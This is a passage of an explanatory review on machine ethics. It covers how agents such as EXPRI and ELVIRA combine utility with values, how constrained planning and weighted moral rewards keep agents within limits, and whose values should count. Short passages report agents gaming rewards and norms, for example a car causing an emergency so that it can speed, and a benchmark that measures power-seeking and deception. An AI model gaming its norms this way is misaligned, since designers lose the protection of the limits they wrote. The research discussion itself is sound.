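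The example also shows a drawback of strict priority. Almost every way of posting a photo carries some tiny risk, and the agent would have to choose the setting with the lowest risk even if the difference were one in a billion. Utility would matter only when two settings had exactly the same risk, which would be rare. Ties are more likely in ELVIRA, but only because its value scores are coarse whole numbers.

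Shakerinava and colleagues mention an earlier planning method that softens the rule by letting each objective fall short of its best level by an acceptable amount. If Alice accepts a shortfall of 4 points, the agent treats B and C as equally good on values and chooses B for its higher utility. But she has to decide how large a shortfall to accept, which is again a judgement about how much her values are worth.

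### Setting a minimum

A threshold rule first removes every setting that falls below a minimum score on values, then maximises utility among the rest. With a minimum of 0, it rejects A and chooses B. In *thresholded lexicographic ordering*, a similar method that Gábor and colleagues introduced in 1998, the agent meets set thresholds on some objectives and then concentrates on another. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) argues that an agent needs such rules because merely weighting an ethical constraint is unacceptable.

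In a weighted sum that gives the value score a weight of 2, C scores 21. A setting with a value score of −2 would beat C if its utility were more than 25, so enough enjoyment can always outweigh a violation. A minimum value score of 0 would rule out that setting however enjoyable it was.

This argument is persuasive for acts that Alice would never accept, such as revealing a child's address, but less so for ordinary compromises between friends. A threshold rules out any option whose value score is even slightly below the minimum, and gives no credit for scoring above it. With a minimum of 0, the agent would choose a setting that scores 12.1 on utility and 0 on values over one that scores 12 on utility and 10 on values.

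The designer also has to choose the minimum, which can affect the result as much as a weight. In the example, the agent selects A if the minimum is −2, B if it is 0, and C if it is 5. If every setting falls below the minimum, the agent needs another rule, perhaps to recommend the setting that scores highest on values or to recommend against posting the photo.

A minimum on the total value score also allows losses on particular values. EXPRI's compromise would meet a minimum that rules out net demotion of Bob's values, even though it demotes conservation, his most important value. If Bob meant that nothing should override conservation, his agent would need a separate minimum for that value.

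The same problem comes up in training language models to be both helpful and safe. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) reports that adding the two aims together often makes a model less helpful, or worse at reasoning, as it becomes safer. It cites a training method that uses Chebyshev scalarisation, the rule that picks the option whose largest shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. According to the paper, this ensures that safety never drops below a mandatory threshold.

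Chebyshev scalarisation doesn't by itself guarantee a minimum score on values. Suppose the only two options score (20, −1) and (5, 5) on utility and values, so the ideal point is (20, 5). The first option falls 6 short on values and the second falls 15 short on utility. With equal weights, the rule picks the first because its largest shortfall is smaller, even though it would fail a minimum of 0 on values. A large enough weight on values would change this choice, but a designer who needs a guarantee would do better to check the minimum separately.

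### The rule in EXPRI and ELVIRA

EXPRI and ELVIRA use the product, with a correction for negative scores. Their sharing settings specify the maximum number of links between a viewer and a person in the photo, and the minimum closeness of each link. The compromise for Alice, Bob and Charlie allows up to two links, each with a closeness of at least 3. Someone can see the photo only if they meet both conditions for all three friends.

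To calculate a user's utility, EXPRI gives each viewer a weight of i/d, where i is the closeness of the relationship and d is the number of links. It then calculates

u = W − X + a × E,

where W is the total weight of people the user wanted to include and who can see the photo, X is the total for people she wanted to include but who can't see it, and E is the total for extra people who can see it against her preference. The number a is 1 if she would rather overshare than undershare and −1 if she would rather undershare.

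The compromise includes five people Alice wanted, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 5 and 4.5, and leaves out three, with weights of 2, 3 and 2. Her utility is 21.5 − 7 = 14.5. Bob and Charlie each get everyone they wanted, for a total of 16, plus one extra viewer. Bob's extra viewer adds 4 because he doesn't mind oversharing, so his utility is 20. Charlie prefers to undershare and loses 3.5 for his, which leaves him with 12.5.

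The agent then multiplies each person's utility by their value score and adds up the results.

| User | Utility | Value score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 14.5 | 4 | 58 |
| Bob | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Charlie | 12.5 | 2 | 25 |
| Total | | | 123 |

In EXPRI's example, the compromise has the highest total of the four settings, so Alice's agent recommends it. The other three are the settings that Alice, Bob and Charlie each asked for.

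ELVIRA adds the possibility of showing an altered version of the photo, for instance with some faces blurred, to people whom the setting excludes from the original. Its utility formula is

u = W − α × X + a × (E + β × F),

where F is the total weight of people the user didn't want to include and who can't see the original. If the agent shares only the original, α is 1 and β is 0. If it also shares an altered version, both lie between 0 and 1. Alice then loses less when a friend can't see the original, while an unwanted viewer of the altered photo has a small effect that depends on whether she minds oversharing. ELVIRA also lets a take any value from −1 to 1, so a user can be indifferent or have only a mild preference.

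Neither version of the formula fully separates utility from values. *ELVIRA* (Mosca and Such, 2021) scores values using a table in which a setting promotes self-enhancement if it gives the user better utility and demotes it if it gives her worse utility. Utility therefore affects both numbers that the agent multiplies. The effect is strongest for users who rank self-enhancement first, because it then has the largest weight in the value score.

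The need for a true zero is also a problem here. Alice's utility from the compromise includes 9 points for Bob and Charlie, who are in the photo and can see it under any setting. These points would not affect her ranking of the settings in a weighted sum, but they do in a product, because they are multiplied by a different value score for each setting. Without them, Alice's score for the compromise would be 5.5 × 4 = 22 instead of 58.

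EXPRI's figures imply that Alice's own preferred setting would give her a utility of 22.5, compared with 14.5 from the compromise. The setting promotes her second and third values but demotes her first and fourth, so her value score is −4 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 0. The product of her utility and value score is therefore 0, whatever her utility.

### When more benefit lowers the score

Multiplying a negative utility by a negative value score gives a positive number, which would reward a setting for being bad in both respects. In EXPRI's example, Bob prefers to limit the audience to the three friends. For Alice, this setting has a utility of 9 − 19.5 = −10.5 and a value score of −4. The plain product is 42, not far below her 58 for the compromise.

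EXPRI avoids this by making the score negative unless utility and values are both positive:

s = |u| × |v| if u > 0 and v > 0, and s = −|u| × |v| otherwise.

Alice's score for Bob's setting is then −42. Mosca and Such gave ELVIRA's score as u × v, without this correction, but ELVIRA's designers included the correction in their later, longer account.

The correction leaves another problem. In an invented example, Alice has to choose between a setting that scores (30, −1) and one that scores (10, −2). The first dominates the second because it is better on both criteria. But the agent gives the first an overall score of −30 and the second −20, so it recommends the worse setting.

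This happens because the value score is negative. A larger utility then makes the product more negative, so the agent counts Alice's enjoyment against the option. Similarly, when utility is negative and the value score is positive, a higher value score makes the product more negative.

| Utility | Value score | Effect of more utility | Effect of a higher value score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Raises the score | Raises the score |
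| Negative | Negative | Raises the score | Raises the score |
| Positive | Negative | Lowers the score | Raises the score |
| Negative | Positive | Raises the score | Lowers the score |

If Alice were the only person involved, a setting that is positive on both criteria would always beat one with mixed signs, so the flaw would matter only when no setting was positive on both. With several people, it can matter more often. Suppose two settings both score (5, 4) for Alice, but score (30, −1) and (10, −2) for Bob. The totals are 20 − 30 = −10 and 20 − 20 = 0. The agent recommends the second setting, although it's no better for Alice and worse for Bob on both criteria.

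This seems to contradict the ELVIRA paper's proof that the agent always recommends the optimal audience, defined as the one most coherent with everyone's utility and values. The proof is by contradiction. If a more desirable audience existed, it would have a higher total score, or the same total with better value scores, or the co-owners would accept it but reject the recommended one. The agent checks for all three possibilities before it makes a recommendation, so no more desirable audience can exist.

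The argument works if "more desirable" means one of these three things. But the setting that scores (30, −1) is more desirable than the one that scores (10, −2) in a sense the proof doesn't cover. The result therefore shows that ELVIRA's choice is optimal by ELVIRA's own score, but doesn't show that the choice lies on the Pareto front.

The acceptance check doesn't help either, because ELVIRA assumes that co-owners will accept any audience with the highest total score. In effect, the agent picks the highest total and uses value scores to break ties. It also considers only each person's preferred setting and one compromise, each with or without an altered version of the photo. For three people that makes at most eight options, and a better compromise may not be among them.

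A simple repair would remove dominated settings before calculating scores. The agent would then discard (10, −2) whenever (30, −1) was available. But higher utility would still lower the score of any remaining setting with a negative value score. For example, neither (30, −2) nor (1, −1) dominates the other, so the agent would score them at −60 and −1 and choose the second. Some users who care strongly about values might agree with that choice, but the agent would make it for everyone, and the gap between the scores would grow as the first setting became more enjoyable. A more thorough repair would use the product only for settings that are positive on both criteria, and a different rule, such as a weighted sum, when there are none.

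### What the simulations measured

ELVIRA's designers compared the agent with three simpler models in computer simulations. One chose the audience with the highest total utility, another the audience with the highest total value score, and a third, which they called the Facebook model, used the uploader's preferred setting. For each model, they measured the average utility and value score that users got from the recommended settings.

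Most of the experiments used artificial social networks in which a few people have many connections and most have few. The researchers varied the number of users from 100 to 2,500 and the number of people in each photo from two to ten. They also varied how much users minded oversharing and how much an altered photo affected utility. The last experiment used three portions of the real Facebook network, with 769, 1,446 and 4,039 users, and simulated 500 conflicts on each. In all the experiments, the researchers assigned users' value orders, sharing preferences and degrees of closeness at random.

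The results were similar throughout. The utility-only model gave the most utility and the values-only model gave the best value scores, while ELVIRA usually came second on both. The gap in utility between ELVIRA and the utility-only model shrank as more people appeared in the photo. Changing how much the altered photo counted did not significantly affect the utility ELVIRA's users got.

On the Facebook networks, the designers reported the following effect sizes, averaged over the three. A positive number means that ELVIRA did better.

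| ELVIRA compared with | Utility | Value score |
|---|---|---|
| Utility-only model | −0.29 | 1.09 |
| Values-only model | 0.32 | −0.38 |
| Uploader's preference | 0.35 | 1.60 |

They called all these effects medium or large. The numbers look like standardised differences, which divide the gap between two averages by the spread of the results. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, so the differences in utility are modest. Mosca and Such had earlier reported somewhat different figures for the same networks, including −0.4 for utility and 1.45 for values compared with the utility-only model, but no comparison changed direction.

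Much of this pattern follows from the design, because each single-criterion model is judged partly on what it maximises. If all the models choose from the same settings, ELVIRA can at best match the utility-only model on total utility and the values-only model on values. The sizes of the gaps are more informative. ELVIRA scored a little lower on utility than the utility-only model but much higher on values. Its loss in values relative to the values-only model was slightly larger than its gain in utility, at least in these standardised units.

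ELVIRA's designers concluded that it offers the best trade-off between utility and values. The results support this in the comparison with the uploader's preference, where ELVIRA did better on both criteria. That baseline may be too easy to beat, though, because some real uploaders think about their friends' wishes before they post. Against the other two models, whether ELVIRA's trade-off is the best depends on how much values matter compared with utility. Someone who cared only slightly about values could prefer the utility-only model on the same evidence.

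The random preferences also limit what the simulations can show about real users. People who rank conservation highly may tend to want smaller audiences, which would make their utility and values agree more often, but random assignment removes any such link. Because the researchers reported averages, it is also unclear how often ELVIRA recommended a dominated setting.

The comparison also left out the most obvious alternative, a weighted sum. Suppose an assessor decides that a point on values is worth w points of utility and combines the two averages used in the comparison accordingly. An agent that chose the setting with the highest u + w × v in every conflict would get the best possible combined score, because the overall average is the sum of the scores from each conflict divided by a constant. ELVIRA could at most have equalled that score, whatever w the assessor chose.

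A weighted sum isn't necessarily the better rule for Alice, because averages don't show the main advantage of multiplying, which is avoiding settings that are excellent on one criterion and poor on the other. An agent that gave her (20, 0) for one photo and (0, 20) for the next would average 10 on each criterion and look better than one that gave her (9, 9) both times. A fairer test of ELVIRA's rule would count how often each agent left someone with a very low score on either criterion.

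## How can an agent pursue a goal over many steps without breaking moral limits?

A designer can keep an agent within moral limits in two main ways. One is to rule out every policy that breaks the limits and let the agent choose the best of the rest. The other is to penalise violations so heavily that the agent never gains by committing them. Both can guarantee good behaviour in small, well-understood settings, though the agent usually performs its task less well. The guarantee is weaker if the limits allow occasional violations, because an agent can then stay within them on average and still sometimes behave very badly.

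### From single choices to policies

Unlike an agent that recommends a sharing setting, a self-driving car makes a series of choices, each of which affects what it can do next. If the car checks each turn against a rule to keep its distance from children, it could make three permissible turns and end up in a narrow street outside a school at closing time, where every available action breaks the rule. For this reason, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, object to "ethical governors", which approve or block each action just before the agent takes it, and propose judging whole policies instead.

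They describe the car's task as a Markov decision process, the standard model for decisions in sequence. It consists of states, actions, rewards and the probability that an action in one state leads to another. Here a state might record the car's road, its speed and the number of pedestrians nearby. The actions include turning onto a road and accelerating to a given speed, and the rewards are higher for faster journeys. A policy names an action for every state. Its value is the total reward the car can expect if it follows the policy:

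V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1. An ordinary agent looks for the policy with the highest value, and nothing in that search stops it from speeding past a school.

### Morality as a constraint

Svegliato and colleagues leave the rewards alone and restrict the choice of policy. The developer writes a moral principle ρ that marks every policy as moral or immoral, and the agent solves

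maximise V(π) over all policies π, subject to ρ(π) being true.

They give two reasons for keeping the task separate from morality. A small change to the rewards can change an agent's behaviour a lot, in ways that are hard to predict. A single reward also forces the developer to measure moral violations in the same units as minutes of driving.

The method describes each policy by the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later steps again counting for less. A policy's value is a weighted sum of these counts, and many moral limits can be written as limits on such sums. The developer can forbid an action by setting its count to zero, or limit total harm by multiplying each count by the harm the action causes and capping the sum. Standard linear programming can then find the best permitted policy.

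Svegliato and colleagues encoded three ethical theories in this form. In divine command theory, an act is wrong if a divine entity forbids it. In the theory of prima facie duties, people have several basic duties, which can conflict. In virtue ethics, the right act is what a virtuous person would do in the same situation.

| Theory | What the developer supplies | Which policies are moral |
|---|---|---|
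| Divine command theory | A set of forbidden states | Those with no chance of entering a forbidden state |
| Prima facie duties | Duties, a penalty for neglecting each, and a tolerance | Those whose expected total penalty is within the tolerance |
| Virtue ethics | Examples of how a moral exemplar acted | Those that always take an action the exemplar took in the same state |

These encodings, which the researchers call simplified, capture the structure of each theory more than its content. For example, a developer who thinks God forbids speeding and one who thinks the law forbids it would give the car the same list of forbidden states.

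### The price of morality

A restricted agent can never do better at its task than an unrestricted one. Svegliato and colleagues define the price of morality as the largest loss of value, across all states, that the restriction causes. They measured it for a simulated car on three journeys through a small city. The car could drive 10 miles an hour below the speed limit, at the limit, or 10 above it. The percentages below are relative to the value of the best unrestricted policy.

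| Limits on the car | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: high speed | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Forbidden: high speed, and normal speed among many pedestrians | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Duties, with a tolerance of 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Duties, with a tolerance of 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Cautious exemplar | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Exemplar who also avoids highways and places with many students | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

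The cautious exemplar and the longer list of forbidden states reduce the car's utility by exactly the same amount, although they come from different ethical theories. The exemplar drives at normal speed when there are few pedestrians and slowly when there are many. The list allows the same behavior and also allows driving slowly when there are few pedestrians, but that would only delay the car. In this case, the loss of utility depended more on what the developer specified than on the theory behind it.

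The last row doesn't quite fit the formal definition, which permits an action if any example includes it. Extra examples should therefore give the car more freedom and lower the price. But the price rises, presumably because the car had to both be cautious and avoid busy places. On the second journey, the detour nearly doubles the cost of the trip.

Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to program a set of moral requirements in two ways, by changing the rewards and by filling in duties and penalties. The car could commit certain lesser violations at most once in expectation, and could never drive at high speed among many pedestrians. With the duties, every expert produced a policy that was as fast as possible and had exactly one expected violation. With the rewards, most produced a car that was either too aggressive or slower than it needed to be. Programming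 the duties took 24 minutes on average, compared with 45 for the rewards. The sample was small, and the test favoured the duties because that format directly expresses a limit on expected violations.

A constraint can also be impossible to satisfy. The method then finds no policy, and the developer has to reconsider the limits or the task. Even when it does find a policy, the guarantee covers only what the developer thought to include. Svegliato and colleagues give the example of a car that takes account of pedestrians but not wildlife, and suggest that the owner's manual should say so. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein) later extended the approach to problems where the developer must also specify a moral community, roughly those whose interests count.

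### Morality in the reward

Many agents learn by trial and error from a single reward. A designer can build morality into that reward and then use any standard learning method, but it is hard to decide how much weight the moral part should have.

Suppose an agent gains 10 points by violating a moral limit, and the violation carries a moral penalty of 4. If the designer multiplies the penalty by a weight w, the violation is worth 10 − 4w. With a weight of 2 the agent still gains 2 points by violating the limit, and with a weight of 3 it loses 2. The weight must exceed 2.5 for the agent to prefer respecting the limit. At exactly 2.5 the agent has no preference, so it might violate the limit anyway.

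In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021) give an agent three rewards: one for its own goal, a negative one for breaching norms and a positive one for praiseworthy acts. They keep the two moral rewards separate so that good deeds can't make up for breaches. An ethical policy does as well as possible on both, and the designer wants the agent to learn whichever ethical policy is best for its own goal. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved that some weight on the moral rewards is always large enough to ensure this, provided the agent is able to behave ethically at all.

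In the proof, an unethical policy may earn more than an ethical one for the agent's own goal, but only by a finite amount, and it always does worse on the moral rewards. A large enough weight on those rewards therefore makes it worse overall. There are finitely many policies to consider, so the designer can set the weight slightly above the largest one needed for any unethical policy. Only ethical policies can then be optimal.

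One example is a game in which an agent finds garbage blocking its path. It can throw the garbage at another agent, move it aside harmlessly, or take it to a bin, which takes longest. The agent gets 20 points for reaching its destination and loses 1 for each step before that. Separate moral rewards give it −10 for hitting the other agent and +10 for using the bin. Three different policies can be best, depending on how much weight the moral rewards get relative to the other points.

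| Policy | Own goal | Norms | Praise | Weights for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | Below 0.24 |
| Move it aside harmlessly | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Take it to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | Above 0.7 |

Setting the totals equal gives the boundaries. Hitting the other agent and moving the garbage aside tie when 4.67 − 10w = 2.27, so w is 0.24. Moving it aside and using the bin tie when 2.27 = 0.59 + 2.4w, so w is 0.7. The algorithm automates this search by finding all the policies that are best for some weight, picking out the ethical ones, and solving for the weight at which they score higher than the rest. With the weight set to 0.71, a standard learning program learned to take the garbage to the bin.

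By Svegliato and colleagues' measure, acting morally greatly lowers the agent's score in this game. The agent loses 2.40 of its 4.67 points by not hitting anyone, and another 1.68 by using the bin. Most people would call not hitting anyone a duty and using the bin a kindness, but the method makes both compulsory because an ethical policy must earn as much praise as possible. A designer who wanted to enforce only the duty could choose a weight between 0.24 and 0.7.

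The required weight can also become very large. Suppose a policy gains 10 points and leads to a violation only 1% of the time. With a moral penalty of 4, the expected penalty is 0.04, so the weight must exceed 250 to outweigh the gain. Ruling out even unlikely violations gives morality almost absolute priority, with the same drawback as in one-off choices. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a version of the method that uses the smallest weight needed for the guarantee, but this doesn't help when that weight is large.

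Finding every policy that is best for some weight takes much more computation than finding one good policy, which limits the method to simple problems. Rodriguez-Soto and Rodriguez-Aguilar extended it to several agents in 2023. In 2024, Rodriguez-Soto, Marchesini and colleagues noted that the extension worked only on small problems and proposed a version that uses deep learning. Mayoral-Macau's *Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments* describes the broader idea as designing the environment an agent learns in instead of modifying the agent.

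Both designs rely on the designer to state the norms correctly. Alcaraz (2026) warns in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* of "norm avoidance", in which an agent learns to game its norms much as other agents learn to game their rewards. For example, if a norm against speeding lapses in an emergency, a car might benefit from causing one, because it could then speed without violating the norm as the designer wrote it.

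### Does the tension persist in richer settings?

The city and the garbage game are small enough for a computer to work through every state. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Pan, Chan and colleagues released in 2023, measured the conflict between reward and ethics in a richer setting of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than half a million scenarios. Language models labelled the scenarios for harmful behaviour, such as seeking power or deceiving others, so that researchers could compare an agent's points with the harm it did to win them. Pan and colleagues found some tension between maximising reward and behaving ethically, but they could steer language-model agents towards less harmful choices and improve the trade-off.

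The language models they tested are now several generations old. More recent evidence comes from a different kind of agent. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, trained agents to play Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers resources and develops technology. They set three moral limits, each of which was meant to rule out an easy way to score:

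- Don't kill harmless creatures, which are a convenient source of food. The agent can grow plants instead.
- Don't harvest more than eight units of wood in an episode, meaning one complete game.
- Don't kill hostile creatures that are more than five tiles away.

An agent without limits scored about 37 points per episode and killed a harmless creature in 95% of episodes. Singh and colleagues tried four ways of training agents not to kill, and all four could bring the killing close to zero. Each lowered the score by between 5.2 and 6.2 points, or about 16%. Because such different methods lowered the score by similar amounts, the loss probably comes more from the game than from any weakness in the training. The third limit had almost no effect, because even the agent without limits hardly ever attacked from a distance.

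The tension therefore remains in agents that learn only from a game's rewards. Current language models have also learned from a great deal of human writing about right and wrong, so the result doesn't show how they would behave in the same situation.

### Why averages can mislead

An agent that averages one violation per episode might commit exactly one in every episode, or none in nine episodes out of ten and ten in the other. If the agent drove a car, few people would be equally happy to ride with it in both cases.

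This problem arises only when the designer tolerates some violations, as with the prima facie duties. If the limit is zero and violations can only add to the total, an average of zero means that no episode had any. On one of Svegliato and colleagues' journeys, the car with the highest tolerance chose randomly between high and normal speed on its first road. Its expected penalty stayed within the limit, but its speed on a given day depended partly on chance.

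A designer can prevent this by judging each episode separately. Suppose an episode's 30 points count only if it contains at most one violation. If the designer averages the violations first, both agents have one per episode and score 30. If the designer applies the rule to each episode and then averages the scores, the steady agent scores 30, but the erratic one scores 0.9 × 30 = 27. In symbols, the first method calculates u(E[G]) and the second E[u(G)], where G is the outcome of an episode and u is the rule that turns it into a score. With a weighted sum, both methods give the same answer, so no choice of weights can make the steady agent score higher.

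Singh and colleagues built such a rule into one of their four training methods. The agent's score for an episode is approximately

u = R − v if v ≤ k, and u = −v otherwise,

where R is the number of points from the game, v the number of violations and k the number allowed. With 34 points and a budget of one, an episode with one violation scores about 33 and an episode with two scores about −2. After every step, the agent receives the change in this score as its reward, so the rewards add up to the score for the whole episode. It can also see its running totals, since what it should do next depends on how much of the budget it has used.

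The other three methods were a fixed penalty, a weighted sum with a range of weights, and an adaptive penalty. Some versions of the fixed penalty also ended the episode after too many violations. The adaptive penalty rises when the average number of violations is above a target and falls when it is below. The researchers compared agents with similar scores over about 2,400 episodes each. These are the results for the limit on killing.

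| Training method | Average points | Episodes with more than one violation | Average violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Adaptive penalty | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The weighted sum looks much worse, but its agent also committed nearly twice as many violations per step on average, so its bad episodes partly reflect more killing overall. The adaptive penalty is a better comparison because its average points and violations were both close to those of the agent with the budget. The budget agent still did slightly better. The difference was much larger for the limit on wood, where 10% of the budget agent's episodes had more than one violation, compared with 55% for the adaptive penalty. However, one of the training runs for that limit failed, and each agent had only three runs.

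The running totals gave the budget agent extra information, which could have explained the result. To check, Singh and colleagues gave the same totals to a weighted-sum agent. Its worst episodes were about as bad as those of an ordinary weighted-sum agent with a similar score, which suggests that the budget rule made the difference.

In another experiment, a program had to learn the rule from examples. It was given pairs of episodes, each labelled with the better one, and fitted a scoring function to them. This worked where the examples included many violations. For the limit on distant attacks, no example contained more than one violation, and the program learned to score an episode with three violations above an episode with one. An agent that learns moral limits from examples with few violations may therefore have no sensible guidance after it has broken a limit.

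### When does it matter how harm is spread?

The agent with the budget killed at least as many creatures on average as the agent with the adaptive penalty. It killed at least one in about half of its episodes (Singh and colleagues give both 48% and 56%), but almost never killed two. Whether this pattern is morally better depends on the harm. Singh and colleagues argue that good conduct in one episode doesn't undo harm in another. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that ten deaths in one episode are worse than one death in each of ten episodes, since the two are equally bad if every creature matters equally.

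How violations are spread matters more when the same person bears all the harm. If an agent posts ten embarrassing photos in a year, it is probably worse for Bob to be in all ten than for ten friends to be in one each. The spread also matters when harm grows faster than the number of violations, as it often does with poisons.

Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, use the example of poisons to show that even judging each episode separately may not be enough. A large dose of a toxic substance can injure someone in a day, while small doses can add up over a month or over years. An employer has to monitor exposure over all three timescales, but the usual methods apply a rule to each step, each episode or the long-run average, not to all three together.

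In the simulation, three workers share three tasks for a month. A worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity multiplied by 1 minus the worker's skill, plus random noise. The most skilled worker has a skill of 0.75 and the most toxic task has a toxicity of 70, so that pairing gives a dose of 0.25 × 70 = 17.5 before noise. The scoring rules penalise doses sharply once they pass about 25 in a day or 400 in a month.

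A program that considered only daily doses kept the most skilled worker on the most toxic task. Each day's dose was safe, but the doses added up to about 525 in a month. A program based on monthly doses rotated the workers and kept everyone's monthly total near 400, though some workers sometimes exceeded the daily limit. A program based on the long-run average mostly protected the two more skilled workers at the third's expense. The researchers expected a program that combined all three timescales to be the most responsible, but it was even worse for the third worker.

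Mertens and colleagues conclude that the problem is too hard for three workers, and that the employer needs more staff or better protection. The scoring rule also seems to be at fault. It gives each worker a monthly score near 1 for a low dose, 0.5 at 400 and near 0 for a very high dose, then adds the three scores. If everyone receives 400, the total is 1.5. If the least skilled worker does the most toxic task every day, the other two receive about 75 and 300, and the total is nearly 1.9. The rule therefore rewards sacrificing one worker even when applied to each month separately. The program that rotated the workers seems to have missed the best policy by its own standard, so some of the differences may come from using a different learning method for each timescale. The researchers present the simulation only as a proof of concept.

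A designer who wants to protect every worker could give each one a separate limit, as in Svegliato and colleagues' approach. If no schedule met every limit, the agent would report this instead of silently choosing a schedule that harms one of the workers.

### Rules, rewards or character?

Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, criticise both designs. They argue that rules work badly in ambiguous or changing situations, and that following them doesn't give an agent lasting good habits. They also agree that a single reward can hide trade-offs, and add that using one encourages the agent to game it. They would rather give agents virtues, meaning dispositions such as honesty that persist when incentives, partners or circumstances change.

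In the worked example with a moral penalty of 4, a weight of 3 is enough to deter a violation that gains 10 points. If circumstances change and the same violation gains 20, the weight must exceed 5. An agent that relearns its policy with the old weight will start to commit the violation, because it complied only while the weighted penalty exceeded the gain. A constraint is more reliable in this case because it doesn't depend on the rewards. But it can fail if the world changes in other ways, for example if a once quiet road is now full of children and the car's model doesn't include them.

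Ghasemi and Crowley propose testing for virtue directly, by changing an agent's incentives or the other agents it deals with and checking whether it still behaves well. This test could be useful for any agent design. They also suggest letting agents learn from imperfect role models. Finally, they suggest combining approaches, so that hard rules filter out the worst actions before the agent chooses between a virtuous policy and one that aims for the best outcomes.

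One of the methods they recommend starts with a template of how a virtuous agent would tend to act. The agent then maximises

J = E[R] − λL,

where R is its total reward, L measures how far its behaviour departs from the template, and λ sets how much that matters. In an earlier experiment that they describe, based on a game about a border inspector, a larger λ made the agent choose the honest action more often. Svegliato and colleagues' exemplars permit only actions that someone has already demonstrated in the same state. A template is more flexible, because it makes some actions more likely without forbidding the rest.

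However, λ is also a weight on morality in a single score. If dishonesty earns enough reward, the agent will depart from the template, just as it would accept a penalty that was too small. Someone also has to write the template, which raises the same questions as writing a list of forbidden states. Ghasemi and Crowley's paper is a roadmap without experiments of its own. They leave open whether any such agent can avoid reducing its ethics to a single reward, and suggest that if it can't, the cause may lie in reinforcement learning itself.

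## Whose values count when the user's morality conflicts with other people's?

If Alice thinks embarrassing her friend Bob is harmless fun, an agent that faithfully follows her values will help her do it. A designer can prevent this by adding ethical principles that don't depend on what users think, or by having the agent weigh the values of everyone affected. Either way, someone has to decide how much each person's values count.

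### Why agreement with the user isn't enough

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) distinguishes two meanings of "values". The word can mean what people see as desirable, which researchers can learn by observation, or ethical principles, which observation alone can't supply. Someone who infers the second from the first commits the naturalistic fallacy, which is to draw a conclusion about what people ought to do from premises that only describe the world. For example, if few people are honest, it doesn't follow that dishonesty is ethical. Similarly, Alice's answers to a values questionnaire can show what she sees as desirable, but not that the setting they favour is right.

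A designer could fill the gap with the premise that machines ought to reflect the values they observe in people. Kim and colleagues reject this premise because people often behave badly. Most people cheat a little, and whole societies have condoned slavery. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned to converse from Twitter users, began to produce racist and misogynistic messages after some users sent it similar ones. A robotic wheelchair learned better behavior, keeping to the right as pedestrians did, but only because its designers had trained it on considerate pedestrians. When designers select good examples, the machine's standards come from the designers' own ethical principles. Kim and colleagues think designers should then state and defend those principles.

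In their alternative, ethical principles set three conditions for an action, and observation shows whether the action meets them. The first is that a person's reasons for acting must still hold if everyone with the same reasons acts the same way. Suppose an ambulance driver wants to use the siren on every trip because it gets her there sooner. If all ambulances did this, other drivers might start to ignore sirens, and her reason would no longer hold. A survey could show whether drivers would ignore them, but not why that should matter morally. The second condition is that the action should maximise total expected benefit among the options that are otherwise ethical, and the third is that it shouldn't interfere with anyone else's ethical plans without their informed consent.

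The condition about interference would protect Bob whatever Alice values, but it doesn't clearly settle a dispute between them. If Alice plans to show the photo widely and Bob plans to keep it among close friends, each plan interferes with the other. Kim and colleagues allow interference with unethical plans, so either may interfere if the other's plan is unethical. Unless another principle rules out one of the plans, the designer needs another basis for deciding who should give way, such as a right to control one's own image.

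### The case for deferring to the user

Even if Alice's values don't make a setting right, her agent might still have good reason to follow them. A designer could hold that an adviser ought to help people live by their own values, within limits set by other people's claims. This premise is itself an ethical one, so reasoning from it doesn't commit the naturalistic fallacy. It is much narrower than the idea that machines should copy whatever people do.

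Autonomy is one argument for it. By Kim and colleagues' own principle, a designer would wrong Alice if the designer's agent quietly steered her away from an ethical plan.

Moral disagreement is another difficulty. Kim and colleagues criticise a program that learned from professional ethicists' judgements, partly because experts notoriously disagree, and cite research which found that ethicists' intuitions differ little from other people's. This evidence makes it equally hard to justify putting a designer's intuitions above Alice's. Relying on arguments instead of intuitions, as Kim and colleagues could say they do, doesn't settle the disagreement. They adopt the principle of maximising total benefit, but grant that one might argue instead for maximising the benefit to whoever is worst off. A designer has to pick one, and on a large platform the choice would apply to millions of people who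 might have picked the other.

How far a system should defer to its user may also depend on what the system can do. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, suggest that users could be free to rank the values in a non-critical system. For systems in general, they expect certifying authorities to supply a ranking. A photo-sharing agent is usually non-critical, unlike an autopilot.

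These arguments are strongest when Alice alone bears the consequences. In a conflict over a photo, Bob has as much claim to autonomy as she does. Deferring to users then means deferring to several people who want different things, so the agent needs a way to combine their views.

### What happens when an agent adds up everyone's scores?

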